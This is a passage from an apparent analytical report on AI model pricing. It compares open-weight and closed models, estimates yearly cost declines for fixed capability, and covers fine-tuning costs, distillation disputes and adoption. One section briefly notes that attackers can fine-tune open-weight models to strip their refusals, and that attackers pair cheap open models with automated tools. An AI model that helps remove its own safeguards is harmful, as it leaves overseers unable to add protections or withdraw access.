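| MiMo V2.6 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | 71 / 179 | 38 and 53 | Pass | Fail |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 3.1 / 3.1 | 38 and 46 | Fail | Partial |
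| MiMo V2.6 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | 23 / 57 | 46 and 53 | Pass | Partial |

MiMo V2.6 Pro is the best match in the table. It is seven points behind GPT-6 Astra and costs a twenty-fifth as much per task. GPT-5.6 Luna was nine points behind its flagship and cost an eleventh as much. But MiMo Pro is Xiaomi's flagship, so it resembles Agent-1-mini only when compared with another company's model. V4.1 Flash and MiMo Flash cost a third to a quarter as much as their makers' best models, much like the small models of 2025.

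### Smaller open-weight models

V4.1 Flash takes up more than 550 gigabytes when stored at eight bits per parameter, so it needs a server with many chips. Google, OpenAI and Alibaba publish models that run on much less hardware.

Google's Gemma 4 comes in four sizes. The smallest two are for phones and similar devices. The Decoder reports that the other two are a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, and a conventional model with 31 billion. The weights are public under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as MIT. The licence for earlier Gemma models restricted some uses, and Google could change it at any time. VentureBeat reports that these terms led many businesses to choose Alibaba's Qwen or the French company Mistral instead.

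In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 license. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and can run on a single high-end chip, according to OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b*. Hosting companies charge as little as $0.05/$0.25 for it, half the price of GPT-6 Luna. When it came out, it was generally better than OpenAI's o3-mini and worse than o4-mini, so it is now far behind newer models.

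Most Qwen models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, are also available under Apache 2.0, and many developers build on them. Xiaomi's MiMo collection includes a nine-billion-parameter model named "Distill-Qwen", which suggests Xiaomi trained a Qwen model to imitate MiMo, much as DeepSeek did with R1.

None of these models is capable enough to be a serious candidate for Agent-1-mini. They matter more for fine-tuning, because a business can train and run them on hardware it can easily rent.

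### How many months behind?

We can estimate how far open-weight models lag by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight score. MiMo V2.6 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 46 on the Intelligence Index on 21 September. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale in early July, scored 47 on the same version of the index, so the lag is at least two and a half months. Claude Fable 5 was already slightly ahead of Sol in July, so the lag is probably three months or a little more. This estimate covers only models that companies have released.

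Among small models there is almost no lag. DeepSeek updated V4-Flash at the end of July, about three weeks after GPT-5.6 Luna went on sale. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the updated model scored 50 to Luna's 51. By September, its successor, V4.1 Flash, was a point ahead of Luna.

The lag varies by subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, V4.1 Flash scored only three points more than Gemini 3 Flash had nine months earlier. The lag is probably shortest in software, where a company can check answers automatically and train a model on millions of them.

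A lag of about three months is at the bottom of the range AI 2027 gives for OpenBrain's rivals. In the scenario, an open-weight model catches up with Agent-0, but the cheap model that changes the market comes from OpenBrain, the leader.

### Are they still cheaper?

Until the summer, open-weight models were clearly the cheapest for their ability. When DeepSeek updated V4-Flash, it charged $0.14/$0.28. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% the day before, but Luna's output still cost more than four times as much.

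On 16 August, DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's output price from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 off-peak (Fortune, 2026). The price fell slightly with V4.1 Flash in September, but off-peak output still costs more than twice what V4-Flash's did in early August. Over the same weeks, OpenAI halved the price of Luna again.

The table shows what the firm with 10,000 contracts would pay if the model writes 2,000 tokens per contract (short output) or reasons first and writes 8,000 (long output).

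| Model and seller | Short output | Long output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $30 | $60 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash from Xiaomi | $34 | $50 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash from the cheapest host | $17 | $29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $42 | $78 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $84 | $156 |

For customers who buy directly from the developer, GPT-6 Luna is now cheaper than V4.1 Flash. It is also cheaper than MiMo Flash unless there is more than about one token of output for every five or six tokens of input. Agents are an exception because they send the same text repeatedly. According to Willison, more than 90% of the input in long agent conversations is billed at the lower cached rate. That rate is $0.01 per million tokens for Luna, compared with $0.003 for MiMo Flash and for V4.1 Flash off-peak.

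The third row is possible only because the weights are public. ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed eight companies selling access to MiMo V2.6 Flash on 4 December. The cheapest, Featherless, charged $0.063/$0.20, less than half Xiaomi's input price. It was also about twenty times as fast as Xiaomi but was available only 96.9% of the time. Another host stored the model at four bits per parameter and accepted much shorter texts, so the product varies somewhat between hosts. Some hosts are outside China, which matters to businesses that are not allowed to send data to Chinese servers.

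OpenAI has thus removed most of the price advantage that Chinese developers had when selling their models directly, but competition between hosts keeps open-weight models cheaper for customers who compare prices. V4.1 Flash and MiMo Flash cost about the same as Luna, so other differences matter more, including the right to modify the model.

### The fine-tuning test

A customer of a closed model can change the instructions, add examples to the prompt, connect the model to other software and choose its reasoning effort. The customer can fine-tune the model only if the company allows it. OpenAI does not allow it for GPT-5 mini. Anthropic allowed it for Claude 3 Haiku in 2024, through Amazon, and Google allowed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, through its cloud service. Even then, the company keeps the fine-tuned model on its own servers and can stop running it. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted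 GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5 mainly on price and test scores.

With an open-weight model, the customer can use any training method, combine the result with other models and run it anywhere. Suppose the contracts firm wants to train a nine-billion-parameter model on its 10,000 contracts and summaries, which come to 220 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training needs about 12 billion billion operations. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take a little over eight hours, which would cost about $25 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour.

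The same calculation for MiMo V2.6 Flash gives 14 hours and about $40, because it has 15 billion active parameters. But the firm would have to hold all 309 billion parameters in memory. At 16 bits each, they take up 618 gigabytes, nearly filling eight 80-gigabyte chips before training begins. In either case, computing would cost the firm far less than the staff needed to prepare good examples, run the training and check the result.

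In DeepSeek's report on R1, a small fine-tuned model beat a larger one at mathematics. The distilled version of R1 with seven billion parameters scored 55.5% on the AIME 2024 problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, scored 50.0%. The larger model was still better at graduate-level science (54.5% to 49.1%) and at programming.

It also didn't last. Seven months after the distilled models came out, OpenAI released the very cheap GPT-5 nano, which scored 85.2% on the following year's AIME problems. A business may waste its effort if it fine-tunes a small model for a task that general models are quickly getting better at. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the task depends on private data or an unusual format, which a new general model will not have learned. Even then, fine-tuning may make the model worse at following instructions, as Thinking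 Machines Lab found.

Open-weight models clearly pass the fine-tuning test if "more easily" refers to permission and control, but less clearly if it refers to convenience. A business with no engineers would find it easier to upload a file of examples to a service than to rent eight chips, though several hosts offer such a service for open-weight models too.

### The dispute over distillation

American officials argue that Chinese developers have caught up partly by copying. In an advisory on 8 September 2026, two days before DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web reported that the six included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs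 to build competing models.

In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The Chinese reply is correct about the technique, since American companies distil their own models, but the complaint is about whose models the developers used and whether they had permission. It is harder to establish how much distillation explains. An outside company can collect a closed model's written answers, but it normally cannot see the probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. DeepSeek lists on-policy distillation as the last step in training V4.1 Flash, so the teacher in that step was almost certainly an open-weight model or one of DeepSeek's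 own.

Reinforcement learning is another important source of progress, and Xiaomi has published figures for it. MiMo Flash and MiMo Pro each made about 750,000 attempts at tasks in under six days of this training. Franzen reports that it cost about $850,000 for Flash and $2.62 million for Pro. Flash's score on DeepSWE rose from 48.7% to 65.7% during the training, according to figures that 17802032796 reproduces from Xiaomi's technical report.

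A gain of 17 points from practice is hard to reconcile with the view that copying explains nearly everything. Copying can still matter, because a model must already be fairly good before it can learn much from such difficult tasks, and distilled answers are a cheap way to get it there. Distillation therefore seems to be one factor among several in recent software progress, though it may have contributed more to the models' earlier training.

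### Withdrawing a model after release

A company that sells access to a closed model can withdraw it, change it or ban a customer. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can stop selling it but cannot take back the copies. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash on 10 September. The outside host Doubleword kept an early version running until 30 October, according to its *DeepSeek V4-Flash*, and then directed customers to the July update, which DeepSeek had also stopped selling. Xiaomi ended its own service for MiMo V2.5 Pro on 21 October, but anyone with the weights can still run it.

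This is useful to a business that has built software around a particular model, because no supplier can force it to switch. But a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release can do very little about it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy for biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might, and found that it still did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either area.

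That test's reassuring result applies only to a model from mid-2025. V4.1 Flash scored 88.1% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5%. But it scored less than half as high as Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

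In AI 2027, Agent-3-mini resists misuse while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, so the danger that evaluators find by fine-tuning it depends mainly on whether someone steals the weights. If OpenBrain had published the weights, anyone with the means to fine-tune the model could have done so without stealing them.

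## How fast has capability become cheaper?

The most careful estimates suggest that since 2024 the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. *AI 2027* quoted an older figure of about fiftyfold. The rate varies greatly with the test and the score. It is also a poor guide to the cost of finished work, because a business that has to check a model's output saves much less. Meanwhile, the most capable models have become more expensive to run.

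### How to measure the price of a fixed capability

The price of a fixed capability at a given date is the price of the cheapest model then available that reaches a chosen score on a chosen test. To measure how fast this price falls, researchers go through the models in order of release and keep each one that reaches the score and costs less than every earlier model that did.

For example, GPT-4 originally scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI lists the following models as the cheapest to score at least that high. The prices are averages that assume three input tokens for every output token.

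| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | $0.12 |

The researchers then fit an exponential trend, which is a straight line through the logarithms of the prices:

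ln P = a − b·t

P is the price, t is the time in years, a sets the starting level, and the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. For this list b is about 3.7, so the price fell about fortyfold a year. Using only the first and last prices would give about 27-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it also reflects the sudden drop in early 2024.

### The Haiku 4.5 case

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 five months after Claude Sonnet 4, with similar coding performance at a third of the price. As a rough estimate, if the price of that performance kept falling threefold every five months, it would fall by a factor of 3^(12/5), or about 14, in a year.

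This is weak evidence, because the rate depends heavily on the release dates. It would be ninefold if Haiku 4.5 had come out a month later at the same price, and 27-fold if it had come out a month earlier. The two models were also equal only in coding, and Haiku did worse at hacking. Both came from one company, while the price of a capability depends on the cheapest seller.

Comparing a single pair of models can give a badly misleading rate of price decline. GPT-5 mini came out less than three months after Sonnet 4 and scored within two points of it on the software repair test SWE-bench Verified, and its average price was about a ninth of Sonnet 4's. Annualizing that drop gives the absurd result that prices fall by a factor of tens of thousands per year.

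A longer list gives a steadier result. These are the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from the earlier comparison that scored at least 72% on SWE-bench Verified, each cheaper than the last:

| Release in 2025 | Model | Score | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | $6.00 |
| August | GPT-5 | 74.9% | $3.44 |
| October | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | $2.00 |
| December | Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | $1.13 |

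An exponential trend through these four prices falls about 18-fold a year, not far from the estimate based on Haiku alone. But it covers seven months, three companies and one test, which each company ran in its own way. It also depends on the 72% threshold. At 71%, GPT-5 mini would qualify at $0.69, and neither Haiku 4.5 nor Gemini 3 Flash would be on the list.

### What the larger studies found

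*AI 2027*'s fiftyfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). "Inference" means running a finished model. Epoch AI calculated how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell, using several scores on each of six tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50.

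The 900-fold figure comes from only four models, all released within seven months in 2024. GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May, and by December Microsoft's small Phi-4 matched its GPQA Diamond score for $0.12. Without Phi-4, the same fit gives a price decline of only about 30-fold a year.

Epoch AI found that the fastest price declines began after January 2024. When it dropped the earlier data, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch AI took this as a sign that price drops had recently accelerated, but warned that the fastest ones might not last. Annual rates calculated from short periods also tend to be more extreme, which may explain part of the increase.

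Epoch AI excluded reasoning models, which use so many more tokens that their price per token is a poor guide to what they cost. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, included them by measuring the cost of running a whole test. That cost is the number of tokens each model used multiplied by the lowest price any seller charged at the time. The old prices come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025.

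Instead of fixing one score, they fitted a single equation to all the scores on a test:

ln(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1−s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each additional point is harder to gain. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs, and β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes over time. The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

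| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Practice versions of the AIME mathematics exam | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

A factor below 1 would mean the cost rose, so the software figures are compatible with no fall. When the researchers included every model, the yearly falls shrank to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. Many of the added models may have been good value in ways these tests do not measure, such as speed.

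Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so much lower than Epoch AI's. They counted all the tokens, left out the earliest and possibly fastest years, and had almost ten times as many models per test. Counting all the tokens may explain less of the gap than the other two, because Epoch AI checked the cost of whole tests for six of its trends and found similar declines. In the trend where the two measures differed most, the cost of the test fell 200-fold a year while the price per token fell 400-fold.

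Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower estimate. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at "very roughly" five to ten times a year. It calls the 2025 analysis less than ideal evidence, because that analysis omitted reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers training their models for the tests.

The 2026 article gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about five million. OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

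OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Luna matched year-old leading models at about 6% of the cost per task, which would be a faster, 17-fold fall. But OpenAI chose the comparison, and leading models are an expensive starting point.

Token prices fall much more slowly when ability is not held constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked prices by market tier and found that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, which is a 1.9-fold and a 1.6-fold fall per year. Prices within a tier fall more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability because customers have received much of the progress as better models at similar prices.

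### Where the savings came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of better hardware, better algorithms and stronger competition. For hardware, they used an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls 30% a year, so the same money buys about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as much performance each year.

To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models. Any hosting company can sell access to these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The prices of open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the AIME problems. Dividing by 1.4 leaves a little over threefold, which the researchers attribute to algorithms. They define the term broadly, so that it includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The remaining difference between open-weight models and the market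 as a whole gives a rough measure of competition:

| Test | Total yearly fall | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| AIME problems | 11.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The factors in each row multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. Algorithms had the largest effect on both tests. Competition contributed much more in mathematics than in science, but the confidence intervals are wide, so the true difference may be smaller.

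The threefold estimate covers only the models that offered the best value. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. The estimate also assumes that sellers of open-weight models always charge close to cost. They do not always do so, since DeepSeek more than doubled the output price of V4-Flash in August 2026.

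The computation needed to train a model to a given capability is also falling, by a factor of about six each year, according to Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). The paper develops a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale, even if the models did not all take the same tests. It then compares each model's position on that scale with the computation used to train it.

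Developers pay for training once but pay to run a model for every token, so a sixfold saving in training does not make a model six times cheaper to use. Under the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, doubling a model's parameters also doubles its training text and so quadruples the computation. Training computation therefore grows with the square of a model's size. If developers need six times less of it to reach the same ability, the model can be about √6, or 2.4, times smaller and would cost roughly 2.4 times less to run. That is fairly close to the threefold estimate from prices, but the match is only approximate because developers train many small models on far more text than this rule requires.

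Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He expects capabilities to improve faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

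Anthropic knows how much computation it uses, which outside researchers have to estimate. But McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its experience may not be typical. Neither statement gives a figure for how much algorithms have reduced the cost of running a model.

### Why the rates differ so much

How fast the cost falls depends even more on the score than on the test. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The first model to reach a new level is usually a large flagship built for performance. Other developers then match that result with smaller models, often by distillation. Once a model costs only a few cents per million tokens, there is less left to save, and further price cuts depend more on cheaper hardware.

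How fast costs fall also depends on the subject. In the MIT data, a model that cost ten cents to run on the AIME math problems did about as well as a model from three months earlier that cost a dollar. Costs fell more slowly for science questions, probably because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers, and because science questions depend more on factual knowledge, where small models tend to be weak.

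These differences affect how impressive a tenfold price cut would be in *AI 2027*. Suppose Agent-1-mini matches Agent-1 and comes out eight months later. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, the price of Agent-1's ability would fall three- to fivefold in that time, so a tenfold cut would put OpenBrain well ahead of the trend. But Agent-1 is a frontier model when it comes out, and at the 31-fold annual rate for the highest group, the price would fall about tenfold in eight months. On that estimate, Agent-1-mini's price would be on trend.

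Overfitting could make all these rates too high. A model is overfitted to a test if its developer trained it on the test's questions, or very similar ones, so that its score overstates its general ability. This exaggerates the rate of decline when the scores of newer or cheaper models are inflated more than those of the expensive models they replace. If every model's score were inflated equally, the measured rate might be about right, though for a lower level of ability.

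Epoch AI noted in its 2025 analysis that developers seem to have used their knowledge of the tests more often since 2024. In 2026 it added that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on tests and seem more brittle in other ways. A business that replaces a flagship model with a cheap one that scores the same may therefore get somewhat less than it expected.

Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which does not depend on such tests. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text after the first phase of training. However, it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to write code and solve science problems, so a fixed loss would be a poor proxy for the abilities customers pay for.

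### Haiku 5.5's real discount

Claude Haiku 5.5's tenfold cut in list price overstates the saving, because its new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, produces more tokens from the same text. Willison measured about 25% more for a long prompt, and Anthropic puts the increase at about 30%. At Willison's ratio, a text that was 10,000 tokens with Haiku 4.5 and cost one cent to read is now about 12,500 tokens and costs an eighth of a cent, an eightfold reduction.

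With the new tokenizer, more documents also exceed 100,000 tokens, and above that length the entire prompt costs five times as much on Haiku 5.5.

| Length in Haiku 4.5 tokens | Length in Haiku 5.5 tokens | Input cost with Haiku 4.5 | Input cost with Haiku 5.5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79,000 | 98,750 | 7.9 cents | 1.0 cent | 88% |
| 90,000 | 112,500 | 9.0 cents | 5.6 cents | 38% |

A customer can often avoid the higher rate by splitting a document in two, if the model doesn't need to see all of it at once.

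Anthropic puts the overall saving at around 75%, according to Kanchwala. The tokenizer and the higher rate could fully explain that figure. If prompts below the limit made up three-quarters of the old bill and longer ones made up the rest, the new bill would be 1.25 × (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5), or 25% of the old one. This split is plausible even though about 90% of requests to the earlier Haiku were below the limit, because each long request costs much more.

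A 75% saving is a fourfold price cut in just under a year, slightly less than we would expect from the studies. But Haiku 5.5 is also a much better model. Rijo reports that its rating on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, is 1578, compared with 614 for Haiku 4.5. The price of Haiku 4.5's level of ability must therefore have fallen more than fourfold.

### Reasoning effort and long agent runs

Customers who pay the same price per token can have very different bills, because a model's reasoning effort affects how many tokens it produces. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at several effort levels. At the lowest, the drawing took about 1,900 output tokens and cost 0.09 cents. At the highest, it took about 67,600 tokens and cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much. The default level is medium, and customers cannot switch reasoning off entirely.

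Agents can also run up large bills because they resend their instructions and history at every step. If the instructions are 10,000 tokens long and each step adds 2,000, the prompt reaches 88,000 tokens by the 40th step, but the model has processed almost two million tokens in total.

Without caching, that input would cost about 20 cents with Haiku 5.5. Anthropic charges $0.125 per million tokens to store new text and $0.01 to reuse stored text, so caching lowers the bill to three cents.

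If the task takes 80 steps instead of 40, the input costs about ten times as much, even with caching. The total number of tokens more than triples because the later prompts are longer. From the 47th step, each prompt also exceeds 100,000 tokens and costs five times as much per token. Many agents avoid this by periodically summarizing their history, at the risk of losing a detail that matters later.

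Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and total cost of agents. Its pages *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)* and *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)* cover the same model, the second with high reasoning effort. The last column of the table is the total cost divided by the number of tasks solved.

| Test | Reasoning effort | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
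|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | Standard | 12 of 50 | $147.89 | $12.32 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | High | 22 of 50 | $65.31 | $2.97 |
| GAIA (research questions) | Standard | 93 of 165 | $130.81 | $1.41 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | Standard | 5 of 45 | $43.93 | $8.79 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific data analysis) | Standard | 19 of 102 | $2.66 | $0.14 |
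| ScienceAgentBench | High | 24 of 102 | $3.41 | $0.14 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Standard | 0 of 65 | $232.36 | – |

The cost per solved task varied almost ninetyfold, although every token had the same list price. In software repair, high reasoning effort nearly doubled the number of solved tasks and cut the total cost by more than half. The model probably made fewer mistakes and so needed fewer steps, which saved more tokens than the extra reasoning used. In data analysis, high effort raised the cost and the number of successes by about the same proportion. On SciCode, the leaderboard team spent $232 and got no correct solutions.

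Even the better software result, 44%, is far below the 73.3% that Anthropic reported for Haiku 4.5 on the full SWE-bench Verified. Princeton's set has only 50 of the 500 problems, so chance may explain some of the gap. The larger cause is probably the agent program, since Princeton used a general one that also handled the GAIA questions. A business that builds its own agent could fall similarly short of the advertised score.

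### The cost of a result someone can use

Customers also pay for failures, and usually for someone to find them. If a customer checks every attempt and tries again after each failure, the expected cost of one accepted result is:

cost per accepted result = (run cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

The customer needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the success rate, and pays for a run and a check each time. The formula assumes that earlier failures do not change the next attempt's chance of success, and that the check never accepts a bad result or rejects a good one.

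A model can be a hundred times cheaper to run and still save the customer nothing once the cost of checking its work is included. Suppose a small model costs $0.02 a run and succeeds 40% of the time, while a flagship costs $2 a run and succeeds 80% of the time. If checking each run costs $2 (four minutes of work at $30 an hour), an accepted result costs (0.02 + 2) ÷ 0.4 = $5.05 with the small model and (2 + 2) ÷ 0.8 = $5.00 with the flagship.

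| Cost of one check | Small model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.05 | $2.50 |
| $0.10 | $0.30 | $2.63 |
| $2 | $5.05 | $5.00 |
| $20 | $50.05 | $27.50 |

Cheap models are therefore most attractive for work that costs almost nothing to check, such as software with automatic tests. For legal or medical work that takes an expert 40 minutes to check, the more reliable model is much cheaper overall.

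When checks are expensive, further price cuts save little. A tenfold price cut from $0.20 a run would have reduced the small model's cost per accepted result by 8%, from $5.50 to $5.05. Raising its success rate from 40% to 50% would reduce that cost by another 20%.

Real failures are rarely independent, so repeated attempts with the small model may only waste money. A customer could instead try the small model once and pass any failures to the flagship. With ten-cent checks, this would cost about $1.70 per task, compared with $2.63 for using the flagship from the start. With $2 checks, it would cost $5.02 and save nothing. The $1.70 and $5.02 figures assume that the flagship still succeeds 80% of the time on tasks the small model failed, but those are probably harder than average.

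### The best performance has become more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test. That cost rose by a factor of between three and eighteen a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. Each new record came from a larger model, longer reasoning or both. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much, the record-holder costs ten times as much to run. The trend is based on only seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests.

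Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress in test scores. Among the best-value models, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of the test constant. Holding cost constant made less difference in mathematics and software, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making the models more expensive to run.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this could become a lasting burden, because reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer reasoning, which customers pay for on every task. Epoch AI replied in a 2026 article that the burden is temporary for any particular task. If an AI could first do a job for $50,000, and costs fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI added that the decline may slow, because models below some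 minimum size probably cannot be capable general agents, however well developers distil them.

Claude Opus 5.5 took the record on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026. It cost less per task than one of the previous record-holders, Claude Fable 5.1, but probably more than the other, GPT-6 Astra.

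## Have lower prices spread the use of AI?

The use of AI has grown enormously while prices have fallen, but there is little evidence that lower prices caused most of the growth. Customers seem to choose models mainly for their capabilities. Most estimates imply that a 10% price cut raises a model's use by about 10% or less, and some of that increase is use shifted from rival models. Prices may matter more over several years, as developers build products that would once have cost too much to run, but researchers have not yet measured that effect well.

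### Three routes to wider use

Cheap models let companies offer AI for free, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 mini, Anthropic with Haiku 5.5, and Google with Gemini 3 Flash in its app and search engine. Free users pay nothing either way, so a price cut cannot attract them directly. A model that is cheaper to run can still help them, because the company can then afford higher usage limits or better free answers.

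The second route is through software whose developers pay for a model by the token. Many of them buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it. Role-play, in which people act out stories with a chatbot, used almost as many tokens as programming, at or below the median price of $0.73 per million. A storytelling app may exchange hundreds of messages with someone who pays a small subscription, so its developer probably could not afford flagship prices. Developers of translation software paid even less, an average of $0.17 per million input tokens in late 2025, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), while developers of software that helps web pages rank higher in search results paid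 $1.40.

Finally, an agent running on an expensive model can hand small jobs to a cheap one, as Anthropic recommends for both Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. If 90% of an agent's tokens moved from GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6 Luna, which costs an eightieth as much, the bill would fall by 89%, and the customer could afford many more agent runs.

It is less clear how many customers do this. Demirer and colleagues also had data on firms that use models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. By mid-2025, about half of these firms used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier. But most firms using several models sent over 90% of their tokens to just one, which looks more like experimenting with models than dividing work between them. The data end before Haiku 4.5 came out.

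More recently, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the company's large Opus models served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but only 10% of conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, its agent for office work. This suggests that programmers want a strong model for the main work. Opus can pass small jobs to Haiku during a session, though, so Claude Code sessions may still use Haiku heavily.

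### More users, or more use per user?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in the fall of 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index. One in four firms in the information sector used AI, about ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. These figures predate the price war of 2026, but the price of a given level of ability had already been falling several-fold a year.

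Token counts grew much faster. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week by October 2026, an almost 14,000-fold increase in 32 months. Some of this growth came from customers who had previously bought tokens elsewhere. However, Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products, so the rapid growth was not limited to one marketplace.

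The number of firms using AI rose 2.6-fold in just under two years, while OpenRouter's token traffic grew more than a hundredfold in a little over a year. The two figures cover different populations, but the gap is so large that most of the extra tokens probably came from customers who already used AI and began using more. Token counts also exaggerate the growth in useful work, because agents use far more tokens per job than chatbots do.

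Lower prices have so far mostly led to more programming, and business use is still concentrated in a few kinds of work. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that ten tasks made up 32% of the traffic from businesses that pay it by the token, a larger share than in its previous report. In the September 2025 data, 44% of this traffic involved computing and mathematical work, and office administration came second with about 10%.

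### What price elasticity measures

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use that follows a one percent change in price. It is normally negative, because use rises when the price falls. For larger changes, if the elasticity ε stays constant:

new use ÷ old use = (new price ÷ old price)^ε

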